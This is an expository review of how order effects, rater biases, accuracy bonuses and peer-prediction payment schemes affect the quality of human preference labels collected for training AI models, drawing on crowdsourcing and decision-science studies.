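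Averaging the scores of more workers did not remove the carryover. When one worker scored each translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Some of that gap may be luck, since it isn't adjusted for the translations' quality. But the coefficients probably understate the effect, because the researchers measured quality by the workers' average score, which already contains any carryover the workers share.

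On a third task, rating the emotions in news headlines, reliable workers showed no significant carryover. Mathur and colleagues suggest this is because six other ratings came between one rating of an emotion, such as anger, and the next, though the dataset may also have been too small to show an effect.

*Sequential effects in preference decision* (Chang, Kim and Cho, 2017) tested whether seeing one photograph affects how much people like the next. Sixteen students rated 30 neutral photographs twice, once after a photograph that other people had liked and once after one that other people had disliked. The same photograph scored 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked one. None of the students guessed what the experiment was about, so raters can't be relied on to notice this carryover and correct for it.

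### Hate speech, product reviews and Estonian texts

Carryover can also pass between two questions about the same item. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the results of a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and others, in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language:

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
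| Hate speech first, then offensive language | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Annotators applied the hate speech label 7.3 percentage points more often when they were asked about hate speech first rather than second. Kern and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger experiment with about 900 people, and the difference shrank to 1.4 points. Question order therefore seems to affect labels, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

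*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) used the data from the larger experiment to examine how the order of the tweets affected their labels. Each person labelled a batch of up to 50 tweets. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but they couldn't test for contrast or assimilation because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order.

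The fixed order also makes the result less certain than it looks. The analysis treats the 44,550 labels as separate observations, but they cover only 3,000 tweets, and each tweet kept the same position for everyone who labelled it. If slightly harsher tweets came early in the batches by chance, the labels from all 15 people who saw them would have added to the downward slope.

Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, varied which reviews people saw first. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 people scored the sentiment of food and hotel reviews from 1 to 5. Starting with the three most positive food reviews lowered the scores overall, and starting with the two most negative raised them, which is a contrast effect. When reviews came in random order, errors were 19% larger on the first five than on the last five, so people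 also seem to have needed a few reviews to learn the range.

A rater describes the same kind of contrast in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025). Three raters scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 texts, most of them picked because the original scores were far apart. One said afterwards that after a run of subjective texts, they may have looked for signs of objectivity in the next one and scored it lower. The two raters agreed much better the second time, with a correlation of 0.68. Gailit and colleagues think that different text orders may explain part of the original disagreement. However, extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second attempt anyway. The rater's remark is a plausible account of carryover, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

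### Does carryover affect preference labels?

Choosing between two responses, instead of scoring each one, removes one source of carryover, the scale shared across judgments. Suppose an excellent pair has made a rater ten points stricter. Responses that would have scored 70 and 60 now score 60 and 50, but the rater still prefers the first. Earlier judgments can still affect later ones when raters habitually choose one side, rate the strength of their preference on a scale, or make several comparisons on one prompt.

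The best evidence on whether people tend to repeat or switch their previous answer comes from simple visual tasks. Urai and Donner (2022), in *Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias*, asked 60 people to judge whether dots on a screen were moving together more or less strongly than in a reference display. The trials were in random order, yet 34 people tended to repeat their previous answer and 25 tended to switch. The tendency was statistically significant in only 12 people from each group, but it was fairly stable between sessions two to four weeks apart. A test that pooled all 60 people could miss much of this, because the two tendencies partly cancel out.

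Giving raters more time on each decision may not stop their previous choice from affecting the next one. Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, fitted the drift-diffusion model to data from six experiments. People's tendency to repeat or switch came mainly from a change in the drift, meaning how they weighed the new evidence, and it appeared in slow decisions as well as fast ones. Suppose the previous choice adds 0.05 to the drift towards the left-hand response and the boundary is 2. A rater then picks the left-hand response in an exact tie 55% of the time. On a clear comparison, the same addition makes almost no difference.

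According to *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, people also become more likely to repeat their previous choice when the right answers tend to repeat, and more likely to switch when the answers tend to alternate. If a platform balanced the sides by alternating where the better response appears, it could teach raters to alternate too. But the finding comes from visual decisions that take seconds, and ten minutes of reading between choices may weaken the habit.

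Existing checks for side bias can't show whether one judgment affects the next. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when its position was random. But a rater who picks first, first, second, second and one who alternates both choose the second response 50% of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the sides swapped and found human labels more than 90% consistent on average. This makes a strong side habit unlikely, at least on those comparisons, but swapping the sides doesn't reveal whether the previous comparison influenced the choice.

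Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response brings back some of the problem that asking them only to choose a winner avoids. After seeing a pair with a very large gap in quality, a rater may call a moderate gap "slightly better". A rater's earlier answers about the same pair could also affect the comparison. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored each response on several qualities before comparing the two, and the final preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. That correlation could come from consistent judgment or from raters making the comparison match the scores they had just given. NVIDIA could have distinguished these explanations by having half the raters compare the responses first.

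In that dataset, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the response read last may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Either way, this is an order effect within a comparison, not carryover from one comparison to the next.

When a rater compares several responses to one prompt, the same response may appear in more than one pair. A rater who chose A over B and justified it in writing may then favour A over C to be consistent. Or an excellent B may make A look weak, and the rater may carry that impression into the comparison with C. Both errors would change which response wins, and randomising which side each response appears on wouldn't remove either.

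No published study appears to have run the regression test on preference labels for AI responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the sequence of questions among the challenges of collecting preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues name presentation order as something a reward model should not learn. A vendor that randomises the order and records it could run the test on its own data. The regression would predict whether a rater picks the left-hand response from the side they chose last time and the gap in quality, estimated from other raters who saw the pair in a different order. The vendor should fit it separately for each rater, so that raters who tend to repeat their last choice don't cancel out those who tend to switch. Replacing "left-hand" with "longer" would show whether choosing a long response makes the next long response more or less attractive.

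### Reducing carryover

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order. Carryover still occurs, but raters no longer share the same error. Suppose the previous item typically shifts a score by five points. If five raters all see the same order, their average is off by about five points. With separate orders, the shifts are independent, and the typical error in the average falls to 5/√5, or about 2.2 points.

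When several comparisons share a prompt, fully randomising the order makes raters reread the prompt each time. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the preceding conversation alone would take an average reader nearly two minutes to read. Under a tight AET, it may be better to keep those comparisons together and shuffle their order differently for each rater. Randomising which side each response appears on, separately for each rater, takes even less effort and counters side habits as well as position bias.

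Some researchers put other questions between judgments. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), a study of how people would prioritise COVID-19 patients, placed "memory-cleansing" questions between two blocks of comparisons. The study compared two ways of choosing the comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the cleansing questions worked. The headline ratings give some reason to think that such questions help, and many preference projects already ask people to justify each choice in writing before they make the next.

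There is better evidence for showing reference examples at the start of a session, though it doesn't come from preference labels. Toker and colleagues added three reviews before the 15 that counted. Error beyond the minimum that whole-number scores make unavoidable was 0.58 with no extra reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with three chosen ones. Practice alone therefore explains about a third of the improvement, and the choice of reviews explains the rest. Under their rules, the first review was not extreme, the second was very negative and the third was middling, and they preferred reviews that people agreed on for the last two. The same rules reduced the error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16. A vendor collecting preference labels might open with one moderate, one large and one small difference in quality, but nobody seems to have tested this.

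Examples can also make raters agree without making them more accurate. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 online workers rate chatbot responses. They concluded that the higher consistency in two of their conditions may have come from anchoring. If every rater starts from the same example, a bad example biases them all in the same direction. A vendor should therefore judge its examples by how accurately raters label comparisons with trusted answers, not by how often they agree.

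Researchers can also correct the labels afterwards. In the worked example, subtracting 0.1 × the previous score would remove the carryover. But the right correction may change during a session. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) gave 240 workers the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Early in the sequence, workers scored the items close together, perhaps because they were saving the extreme scores for later. They spread the scores out once they had seen more of the items, so the best item scored higher when it appeared late and the two worst scored higher when they appeared early.

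A correction for choices between two responses would also have to differ by rater. If a vendor applied one average tendency to repeat to everyone, it would correct the repeaters too little and make the switchers' labels worse. Estimating the tendency for each rater takes many labels. Even with 400 close comparisons, a rater who repeats 55% of the time is only about two standard errors from one with no habit.

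## Bonuses tied to questions with known answers

A vendor can reward careful reading by giving a bonus to raters who get the golden questions right. Raters who can't tell which comparisons count toward the bonus have to read them all carefully. The best experiments on such bonuses used typos and pictures instead of AI responses, and the bonuses helped on some tasks but not others.

### Twenty planted typos

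Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, about the length of a long AI response. The researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes in each article so they could count how many each worker found. All the workers accepted the job for a base payment of 50 cents, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to six pay treatments.

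A third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus, a third received an extra $1 whatever they did, and a third could earn $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Half of each group was also told that finding a single typo would guarantee the base payment. The first typo always came within the first few lines.

| Change in pay | Who was compared | Change in typos found |
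| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 accuracy bonus instead of none | Workers without the guarantee | +1.3 |
| $1 for everyone instead of none | Workers without the guarantee | +1.3 |
| Guaranteed base payment | Workers with no bonus | −1.5 |
| Guaranteed base payment | Workers who all got $1 | −1.3 |
| Guaranteed base payment | Workers with the accuracy bonus | No significant change |

The accuracy bonus improved quality as much as the unconditional $1 and cost less. Workers who were offered the accuracy bonus earned 97 cents on average, compared with $1.50 for those who got the unconditional $1, so slightly under half of them must have reached the target.

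The surprise is that an extra $1 with no conditions helped at all. Ho and colleagues attribute this to fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, the customer can refuse to pay for poor work, and each refusal lowers the worker's approval rating. A flat payment therefore already works like an accuracy bonus with an unstated threshold, and a larger payment gives the worker more to lose. In their model, a worker who produces work of quality *q* expects

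U = *p* × P(base payment | *q*) + *b* × P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*)

where *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c* is the cost of the effort. Both probabilities are the worker's own guesses. If the worker is certain of the base payment, raising *p* does nothing for quality.

The researchers also tested whether gratitude for an unexpected bonus could have made people work harder. In another experiment, workers looked for differences between pictures. Those who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as those who accepted 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra $1, which is evidence against the gratitude explanation.

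The guarantee is harder to interpret because it removed the fear of rejection, but workers also learned from it that one typo was enough, which may have changed what they thought the customer wanted. A vendor that guaranteed raters' pay while still asking for careful reading might see a smaller fall in quality, or none.

A follow-up experiment varied the bonus and the target. A 5-cent bonus had little effect. Larger bonuses helped more, with diminishing returns. With a $1 bonus, workers found 1.2 more typos when the target was 75% of the typos others had found, and 1.1 more when it was 25%, though the second result was borderline significant. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

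### When extra effort improves the work

An accuracy bonus can help only on tasks where trying harder produces better work, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive. One such task was comparing pictures, and workers with an accuracy bonus did better on it than any other group, including those paid a flat $1.50.

The bonus made no significant difference when 220 workers transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. The handwriting task left little room for improvement, because workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. On the recordings they got only 75.4% right, but extra effort helps little when a worker can't make out a word.

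The researchers suggest a cheap pilot test before offering a bonus. They would pay a few workers a fixed amount and check whether those who take longer do better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly, while time and quality had no significant relationship on the two transcription tasks. The test correctly predicted whether a bonus would help on all four tasks, but it doesn't prove that extra time caused the better work, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate. Randomly assigning minimum times would show whether the extra time itself improves quality.

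Extra effort probably improves preference labels when one response contains an invented quotation or a bug that a closer reading would reveal. When two sound responses differ only in style, more reading may not change the choice, and nobody can say which label is correct. A pilot on preference labels would also need golden questions of moderate difficulty. If the answers were obvious, nearly everyone would get them right, as with the handwriting task, and the vendor might wrongly conclude that effort doesn't matter.

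### Changing the bonus or clarifying the instructions

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that changes in a bonus mattered more than its level. Each worker did two tasks in a row. Some clicked a moving target button for three minutes per task and earned the bonus if they made more than 400 clicks. Others had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each task paid a base of 1 cent, and the bonus was 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents.

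The size of the bonus had no detectable effect on the quality of the work when it stayed the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences found, than workers who stayed at 4 cents. For those whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, the change between tasks was worse by 36 clicks, or 0.6 differences. The researchers think that workers judged the second bonus against the first, which is the anchoring effect that Mason and Watts had proposed for flat pay.

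This is consistent with the typo experiment. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, and even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so it may already have drawn out most of the effort people were willing to give. They also excluded the roughly one-fifth of workers who couldn't say afterwards how the second bonus compared with the first. Vendors that cut a bonus partway through a project could leave raters less careful than if they had never offered the higher one. The tasks took only minutes, though, so the effect might fade over weeks.

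Clear instructions can improve labels more than a bonus does. The 307 workers in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* judged whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. A third of the workers had detailed rules, such as one requiring a handrail on any ramp. Another third had a less complete version, and the rest had one general sentence about access without help. Half of the workers could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

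| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| One general sentence | 74.9% |
| With the bonus | 80.1% |
| Without the bonus | 78.2% |

Detailed rules added 10.7 percentage points over the general sentence, while the bonus added 1.9. The bonus made a significant difference only for workers with the detailed rules, who reached 86.7% with it. (The abstract gives 87.5%, but the 86.7% in the results section fits the rounded 87% in a chart caption.) Workers with the bonus took 27% longer per image, so they seem to have tried harder without always knowing what to look for.

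The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, because the researchers used those same rules to decide which answers were correct. A worker who had only the general sentence might reasonably have accepted a ramp without a handrail and been marked wrong. But a vendor's raters are in the same position when their instructions don't specify whether to prefer a short answer to a thorough one, and offering them a bonus doesn't show them which the developer prefers.

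The bonus also depended heavily on luck. A worker who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right. At 85.6% accuracy, the chance is 84%.

### Choosing golden questions with a reward model

Preference labels rarely come with an answer key, so Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find comparisons with clear answers. The model estimates the probability that people prefer response A, and the method calculates

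certainty = 2 × |P(A preferred) − 0.5|

A probability of 73% gives a certainty of 0.46, and one of 99.3% gives 0.99. The vendor uses the comparisons with the highest certainty as golden questions, ideally after experts have removed the doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tested, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of comparisons. One of those datasets, UltraFeedback, used ratings from GPT-4 instead of human choices.

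The method can copy a reward model's bias into the answer key. If the model is confident mainly when one response is much longer, raters will earn bonuses for choosing the longer response. A vendor can limit this by selecting golden questions so that the shorter response is correct in about half of them.

### The 90-person experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of responses to risky prompts and chose the safer response in each. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like ordinary comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence identifying the question as an attention check and specifying which response to select.

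| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks like an ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed the golden questions were more accurate on the rest, so the questions helped identify careful raters. The experiment can't confirm the researchers' suggestion that the ordinary-looking questions influenced behaviour more strongly, because everyone was offered the same bonus. The people who passed may have been more careful to begin with.

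The evidence that ordinary-looking questions identify careful raters better than instructed ones is also weak. The two gaps differ by about four points, but with seven questions per person and 45 people per group, that difference has a standard error of about five points from chance alone. Some careful people may also have failed the instructed questions. One attention check told people to select a response with tips for making an ex-partner feel bad, although the task was to choose the safer response, so someone who read both responses and followed the main instruction could have failed.

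Two questions are too few to decide an individual rater's bonus, since someone who guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. To learn whether the bonus makes people more careful, a vendor could hide the same golden questions in everyone's work, offer the bonus to a random half of the raters, and compare the two halves on labels that don't affect pay. The typo experiment had this kind of control group.

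### Aiming just above the threshold

A pass-or-fail bonus, like the quality threshold in the earlier worked example, gives raters little reason to do more than pass. If care is measured by the commitment level η, the rater chooses the η that maximises

bonus × P(pass | η) − E(η)

where E is the cost of the effort. The best choice is the point where a little more care adds as much to the expected bonus as it costs:

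bonus × (increase in P(pass) per unit of η) = increase in E per unit of η

Extra care matters most to a rater who is close to the threshold, because someone far below it will almost certainly fail anyway and someone far above it will almost certainly pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the reward for extra care follows a bell-shaped curve centred near the threshold, which narrows as the company checks more labels. Each further increase in care takes more effort, so the rater stops a little above the threshold.

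Suppose careful labels on golden questions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so a rater with level of care η has an expected accuracy of (1 + η) / 2. Care costs the rater the equivalent of $100 × η², and the company pays a $100 bonus for getting at least 80% of the golden questions right. Expected accuracy reaches 80% at η = 0.6. The table shows the best choice of η for a rater who doesn't mind risk.

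| Golden questions | Best η for the rater | Margin above 0.6 | Chance of missing the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 2% |

The margin protects the rater from missing the threshold through bad luck. With more check questions, luck matters less, so the rater needs a smaller margin and takes less care. For normally distributed scores, Liu, Cai and colleagues find that the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log *n* / *n*), where *n* is the number of checks. A company that wants more care therefore has to raise the threshold as well as measure more accurately.

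Keeping the threshold vague may also help. In the follow-up to the typo experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers $1 for finding five typos and others $1 for finding 25% of the typos that other workers had found. The article contained 20 typos, so the second target was also five at most, but workers didn't know that. Those with the vague target found 1.9 more typos. Workers who knew they needed five did slightly worse than those with no bonus, although they read just as far through the article. A vendor could tell raters that their answers to golden questions must compare well with other raters' answers, without publishing a number. That would be worse for raters, who already complain about unclear standards.

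### How much more checking helps

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is. The shortfall is the value the company loses because it can see only a sample of checks. With *n* checks, and when *n* is large, it shrinks in proportion to

pass-or-fail bonus: 1 / √(I × *n* × log *n*)

linear contract: 1 / (I × *n*)

A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks the rater passes. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its original size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a pass-or-fail contract. The researchers also proved that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than the linear one.

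The shortfall arises because the company has to offer more on average to make up for uncertain pay. More checks reduce this uncertainty under a linear contract, since good and bad luck average out. Under a pass-or-fail contract, the rater undoes part of that improvement by moving closer to the threshold. In the example above, with 400 questions, a rater who stayed at η = 0.73 would miss the bonus less than 0.01% of the time, but one who cuts back to 0.675 misses it 2% of the time.

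Clear-cut questions reduce the shortfall too. If a rater passes each check with probability (1 + *c* × η) / 2, then

I = *c*² / (1 − *c*² × η²)

A careful rater passes every check when *c* is 1, but only 75% of them when *c* is 0.5, as might happen on closer comparisons. At η = 0.8, I falls from 2.78 when *c* is 1 to 0.30 when *c* is 0.5, so a linear contract would need about nine times as many checks at the lower value to reach the same shortfall.

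These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks but not how large it is, so a vendor can't use them to decide which contract is better with 20 checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also note that a pass-or-fail bonus gives the company clearer control, because the company can predict that raters will settle near the threshold.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A linear contract strong enough to make raters careful may have to charge them for mistakes. In the earlier example of a batch that was worth $160 × η to the company, the ideal was η = 0.8 for a payment of $114. For a rater who doesn't mind risk, the formula of Liu, Wang and colleagues gives

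pay = $320 × share of golden questions right − $174

A rater with η = 0.8 gets 90% right on average and earns $114. A rater who guesses on every question gets half right on average and owes the company $14. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $3.20, so with only ten golden questions, one unlucky mistake costs the rater $32. Few raters would accept such a contract, and a vendor that never charged raters money would have to pay the guesser $0 instead of collecting the $14.

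Some researchers already use milder penalties. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Most used a base payment, and 52 mentioned a bonus. Some bonuses were pass-or-fail, such as $5 for more than 65% accuracy, while others rose with each correct answer. In one study, participants gained 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

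That penalty is too small to discourage guessing between two options, because a guesser still earns 1.5 cents on average. But it makes each extra percentage point of accuracy worth 40% more than it would be with the 5-cent reward alone. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so a penalty could motivate them more than a reward of the same size. Kaur and colleagues mention this possibility but leave open whether penalties work and are ethical.

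For preference labels, penalties are fair only on comparisons with a clear answer. If 80% of careful raters would choose response A, a penalty for choosing B would punish the other 20% for having a different taste. Letting raters skip comparisons would protect them. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a payment scheme by Shah and Zhou that encourages people to answer only when they feel confident. But raters would then skip many of the hard comparisons, which are often the ones the developer most needs labelled.

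### How golden questions fail

Raters who can recognise golden questions can save their effort for those. Suppose a rater is careful on 20% of ordinary comparisons but recognises three-quarters of the golden questions and answers all of those carefully. This rater's commitment level appears to be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 on the golden questions.

Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore want golden questions to resemble ordinary work. But their method deliberately selects the comparisons with the highest certainty, which are unusually easy. An experienced rater may notice that a pair with one excellent response and one terrible one is probably a test.

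Raters can also share answers. The researchers recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, and cite work by Checco, Bates and Demartini showing that raters who collude can defeat such checks. If 100 raters each answer 20 golden questions from a pool of 100, about 20 people see each one, while only three to five people see an ordinary comparison in a project like NVIDIA's. Raters who compare notes in a group chat can therefore spot the golden questions by how many of them have seen each one. A larger pool makes this harder, and a reward model can supply one cheaply. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, the tenth that the model is most certain about would give 4,000 candidates, which the vendor could use a few times each and then retire.

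Even secret golden questions may reveal little about how raters handle hard comparisons. In the study of building entrances, accuracy on accessible entrances ranged only from 86% to 95% across the groups. On entrances with a barrier, which were harder to judge, accuracy averaged 60% with the general sentence and 76% with the detailed rules. A test with only accessible entrances would have missed most of that difference.

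The two golden questions in the Prolific experiment were extremely clear, with estimated probabilities above 99.99%. Under the flattened Bradley-Terry curve, a half-committed rater (θ = 0.5) who skims every comparison would still get these questions right 99% of the time. With 30 such questions, only about a quarter of skimmers would make any mistakes, and the rest would get a perfect score and receive the bonus.

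Slightly harder questions would catch far more skimmers. If careful raters choose the expected response 95% of the time, the same skimmer chooses it only 81% of the time. A vendor that used 30 such questions and withheld the bonus after four or more mistakes would catch about 84% of skimmers, but would also wrongly fail about 6% of careful raters. Requiring a perfect score would fail more than three-quarters of careful raters.

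## Rewards based on agreement and consistency

A vendor without an answer key can still pay for quality by comparing a rater's labels with other raters' labels or with the same rater's earlier ones. These schemes don't need an expert, but they can also reward raters who haven't read the responses.

### Pay for matching another rater

The simplest scheme pays a rater whenever a randomly chosen colleague picks the same response. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can verify, and traces this one to a computer game from 2004. In the game, two strangers described the same picture and scored when their descriptions matched. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx was more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the other player probably wouldn't know the species. Lehmann therefore calls such schemes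 disguised guessing games, in which the best strategy is to guess the majority opinion.

When labeling preferences, raters can base that guess on response length. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of comparisons. The table shows how often two raters would choose the same response, depending on how reliably a careful rater identifies the better one.

| Careful rater's accuracy | Both read carefully | One reads, the other always picks the longer response | Both always pick the longer response |
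| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 68% | 62% | 100% |
| 65% | 54.5% | 56% | 100% |

If careful raters are right 80% of the time, reading raises a rater's chance of a match by six percentage points, so at $1 per match, several minutes of reading earn an average of 6 cents more. At 65% accuracy, reading lowers a rater's pay. A careful rater who prefers the shorter response should still expect 52% of careful colleagues to choose the longer one, and so earns more by choosing it too. In this example, honest labels pay best only if careful raters are right more than 70% of the time, which is the accuracy of always choosing the longer response. Even then, raters would earn most if they all stopped reading and chose the longer response.

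### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scheme in 2004 that can reward minority answers. The Bayesian truth serum asks each rater for a label and for a prediction of how other raters' labels will divide. It then adds two scores:

information score = ln(actual share who gave the rater's answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over both answers of actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share)

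The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. The vendor converts the total score into money. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose response A and 30 choose B, while the average prediction was 80% for A and 20% for B. Raters who chose B get an information score of ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who chose A get ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, because B was more common than predicted and A was less common. A rater who predicted the 70–30 split exactly gets a prediction score of 0, while a rater who predicted 50–50 gets −0.08.

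Raters can earn more by answering honestly under this scheme because their own tastes are evidence about other people's. A rater who prefers B has reason to think B is more popular than the average rater predicts, and so expects B to earn the higher information score.

Prelec's guarantee requires that raters start with the same expectations and that those with the same preference revise them in the same way. Each rater must also expect the others to be honest, and there must be many raters. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often start with very different expectations. Preference projects also often have too few raters, collecting only three to five labels per comparison. With four raters, a single label changes the actual share by 25 percentage points. Researchers have designed versions for as few as three people, but raters would still have to answer a second question about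 every pair.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't need the second question. The vendor treats each label as a forecast of what another rater will choose and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. One possible rule is

pay = $1 − (peer's choice − forecast)²

where the peer's choice is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one. In the example with 65% accuracy, a rater who honestly prefers the longer response should expect a peer to choose it 59% of the time. For a rater who prefers the shorter response, the figure is 52%. The vendor therefore converts the two possible labels into forecasts of 0.59 and 0.52. Rewards for matching would tempt the second rater to lie, but this rule pays best for the forecast that fits the rater's real belief.

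The incentive can be tiny, though. Under this rule, a false label costs the rater the square of the gap between the two forecasts, which is about half a cent here. If careful raters were 80% accurate, the loss would be about 10 cents.

The scheme also has several equilibria, in which no rater gains by being the only one to change strategy. Raters earn an average of about 76 cents per comparison if everyone labels honestly, but 83 cents if everyone picks the longer response without reading. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett observe in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one that pays best.

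In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a repeated game in real time, with payments based on peer prediction. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, whereas most players in a comparison group without peer prediction were consistently honest. Lehmann points out that this is a harsh test, because the players had many rounds in which to coordinate and honesty took no effort. Raters who work separately on different comparisons would find it harder to coordinate, but they also have more to gain by not reading the responses.

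The original form of peer prediction also requires the vendor to know what raters expect before and after reading. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls it unrealistic to assume shared expectations. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make this assumption unnecessary, but three to five raters per comparison are not a large pool.

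### A scheme designed for comparisons

Later schemes avoid the need to know raters' expectations by using several tasks at once, but they assume that the tasks are statistically alike. Comparisons break that assumption because their answers are linked. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment scheme on this link.

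It needs three responses to the same prompt and three raters. The first compares A with B, the second compares C with B, and the third compares C with A. If the first rater chooses A, the payment depends on the other two choices:

| Second rater's choice (B or C) | Third rater's choice (A or C) | First rater's payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | A | +2 |
| C | C | 0 |
| B | A | 0 |
| B | C | −2 |

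If the first rater chooses B, the signs reverse. A rater who honestly prefers A has learned that A is probably strong and B probably weak, so that rater should expect C to do better against B than against A. This makes +2 more likely than −2. A rater who guesses earns nothing on average. The vendor can add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money.

Chen and colleagues proved that under this scheme, raters earn the most by being honest when the others are honest. No other strategy would pay more if everyone used it, though reversing every label would pay the same. The proof requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often, which is true of the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof also requires that any two raters are equally likely to prefer a given response. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judgments of quality but doubtful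 where tastes are polarised. In their example, a person who loves the newest phones might gain by lying if the payment depended on two people who value reliability and low prices.

They tested the scheme on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, calculating what each person would have earned. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone's answers had been random. For this test, the researchers had picked a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan and took more than five minutes over the ranking. They report that the scheme also held up in less uniform groups. But nobody in the test worked for these payments, so it can't show whether the scheme would make people more careful.

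The model leaves out both the effort of reading and the length of the responses. Suppose careful raters compare three responses, preferring the better of two neighbours in the ranking 70% of the time and the best to the worst 84% of the time, as Bradley-Terry implies. A careful rater among careful colleagues would earn an average of 0.26 points per comparison. If everyone chose the longer response instead, each rater would earn 0.67, because length puts the three responses in a consistent order. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies based on the preference a rater forms after reading.

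The payments are also noisy. In the same example, about one in five careful raters would have earned zero or a negative amount after 25 comparisons. A developer that normally generates two responses per prompt would need to generate a third response and buy extra comparisons.

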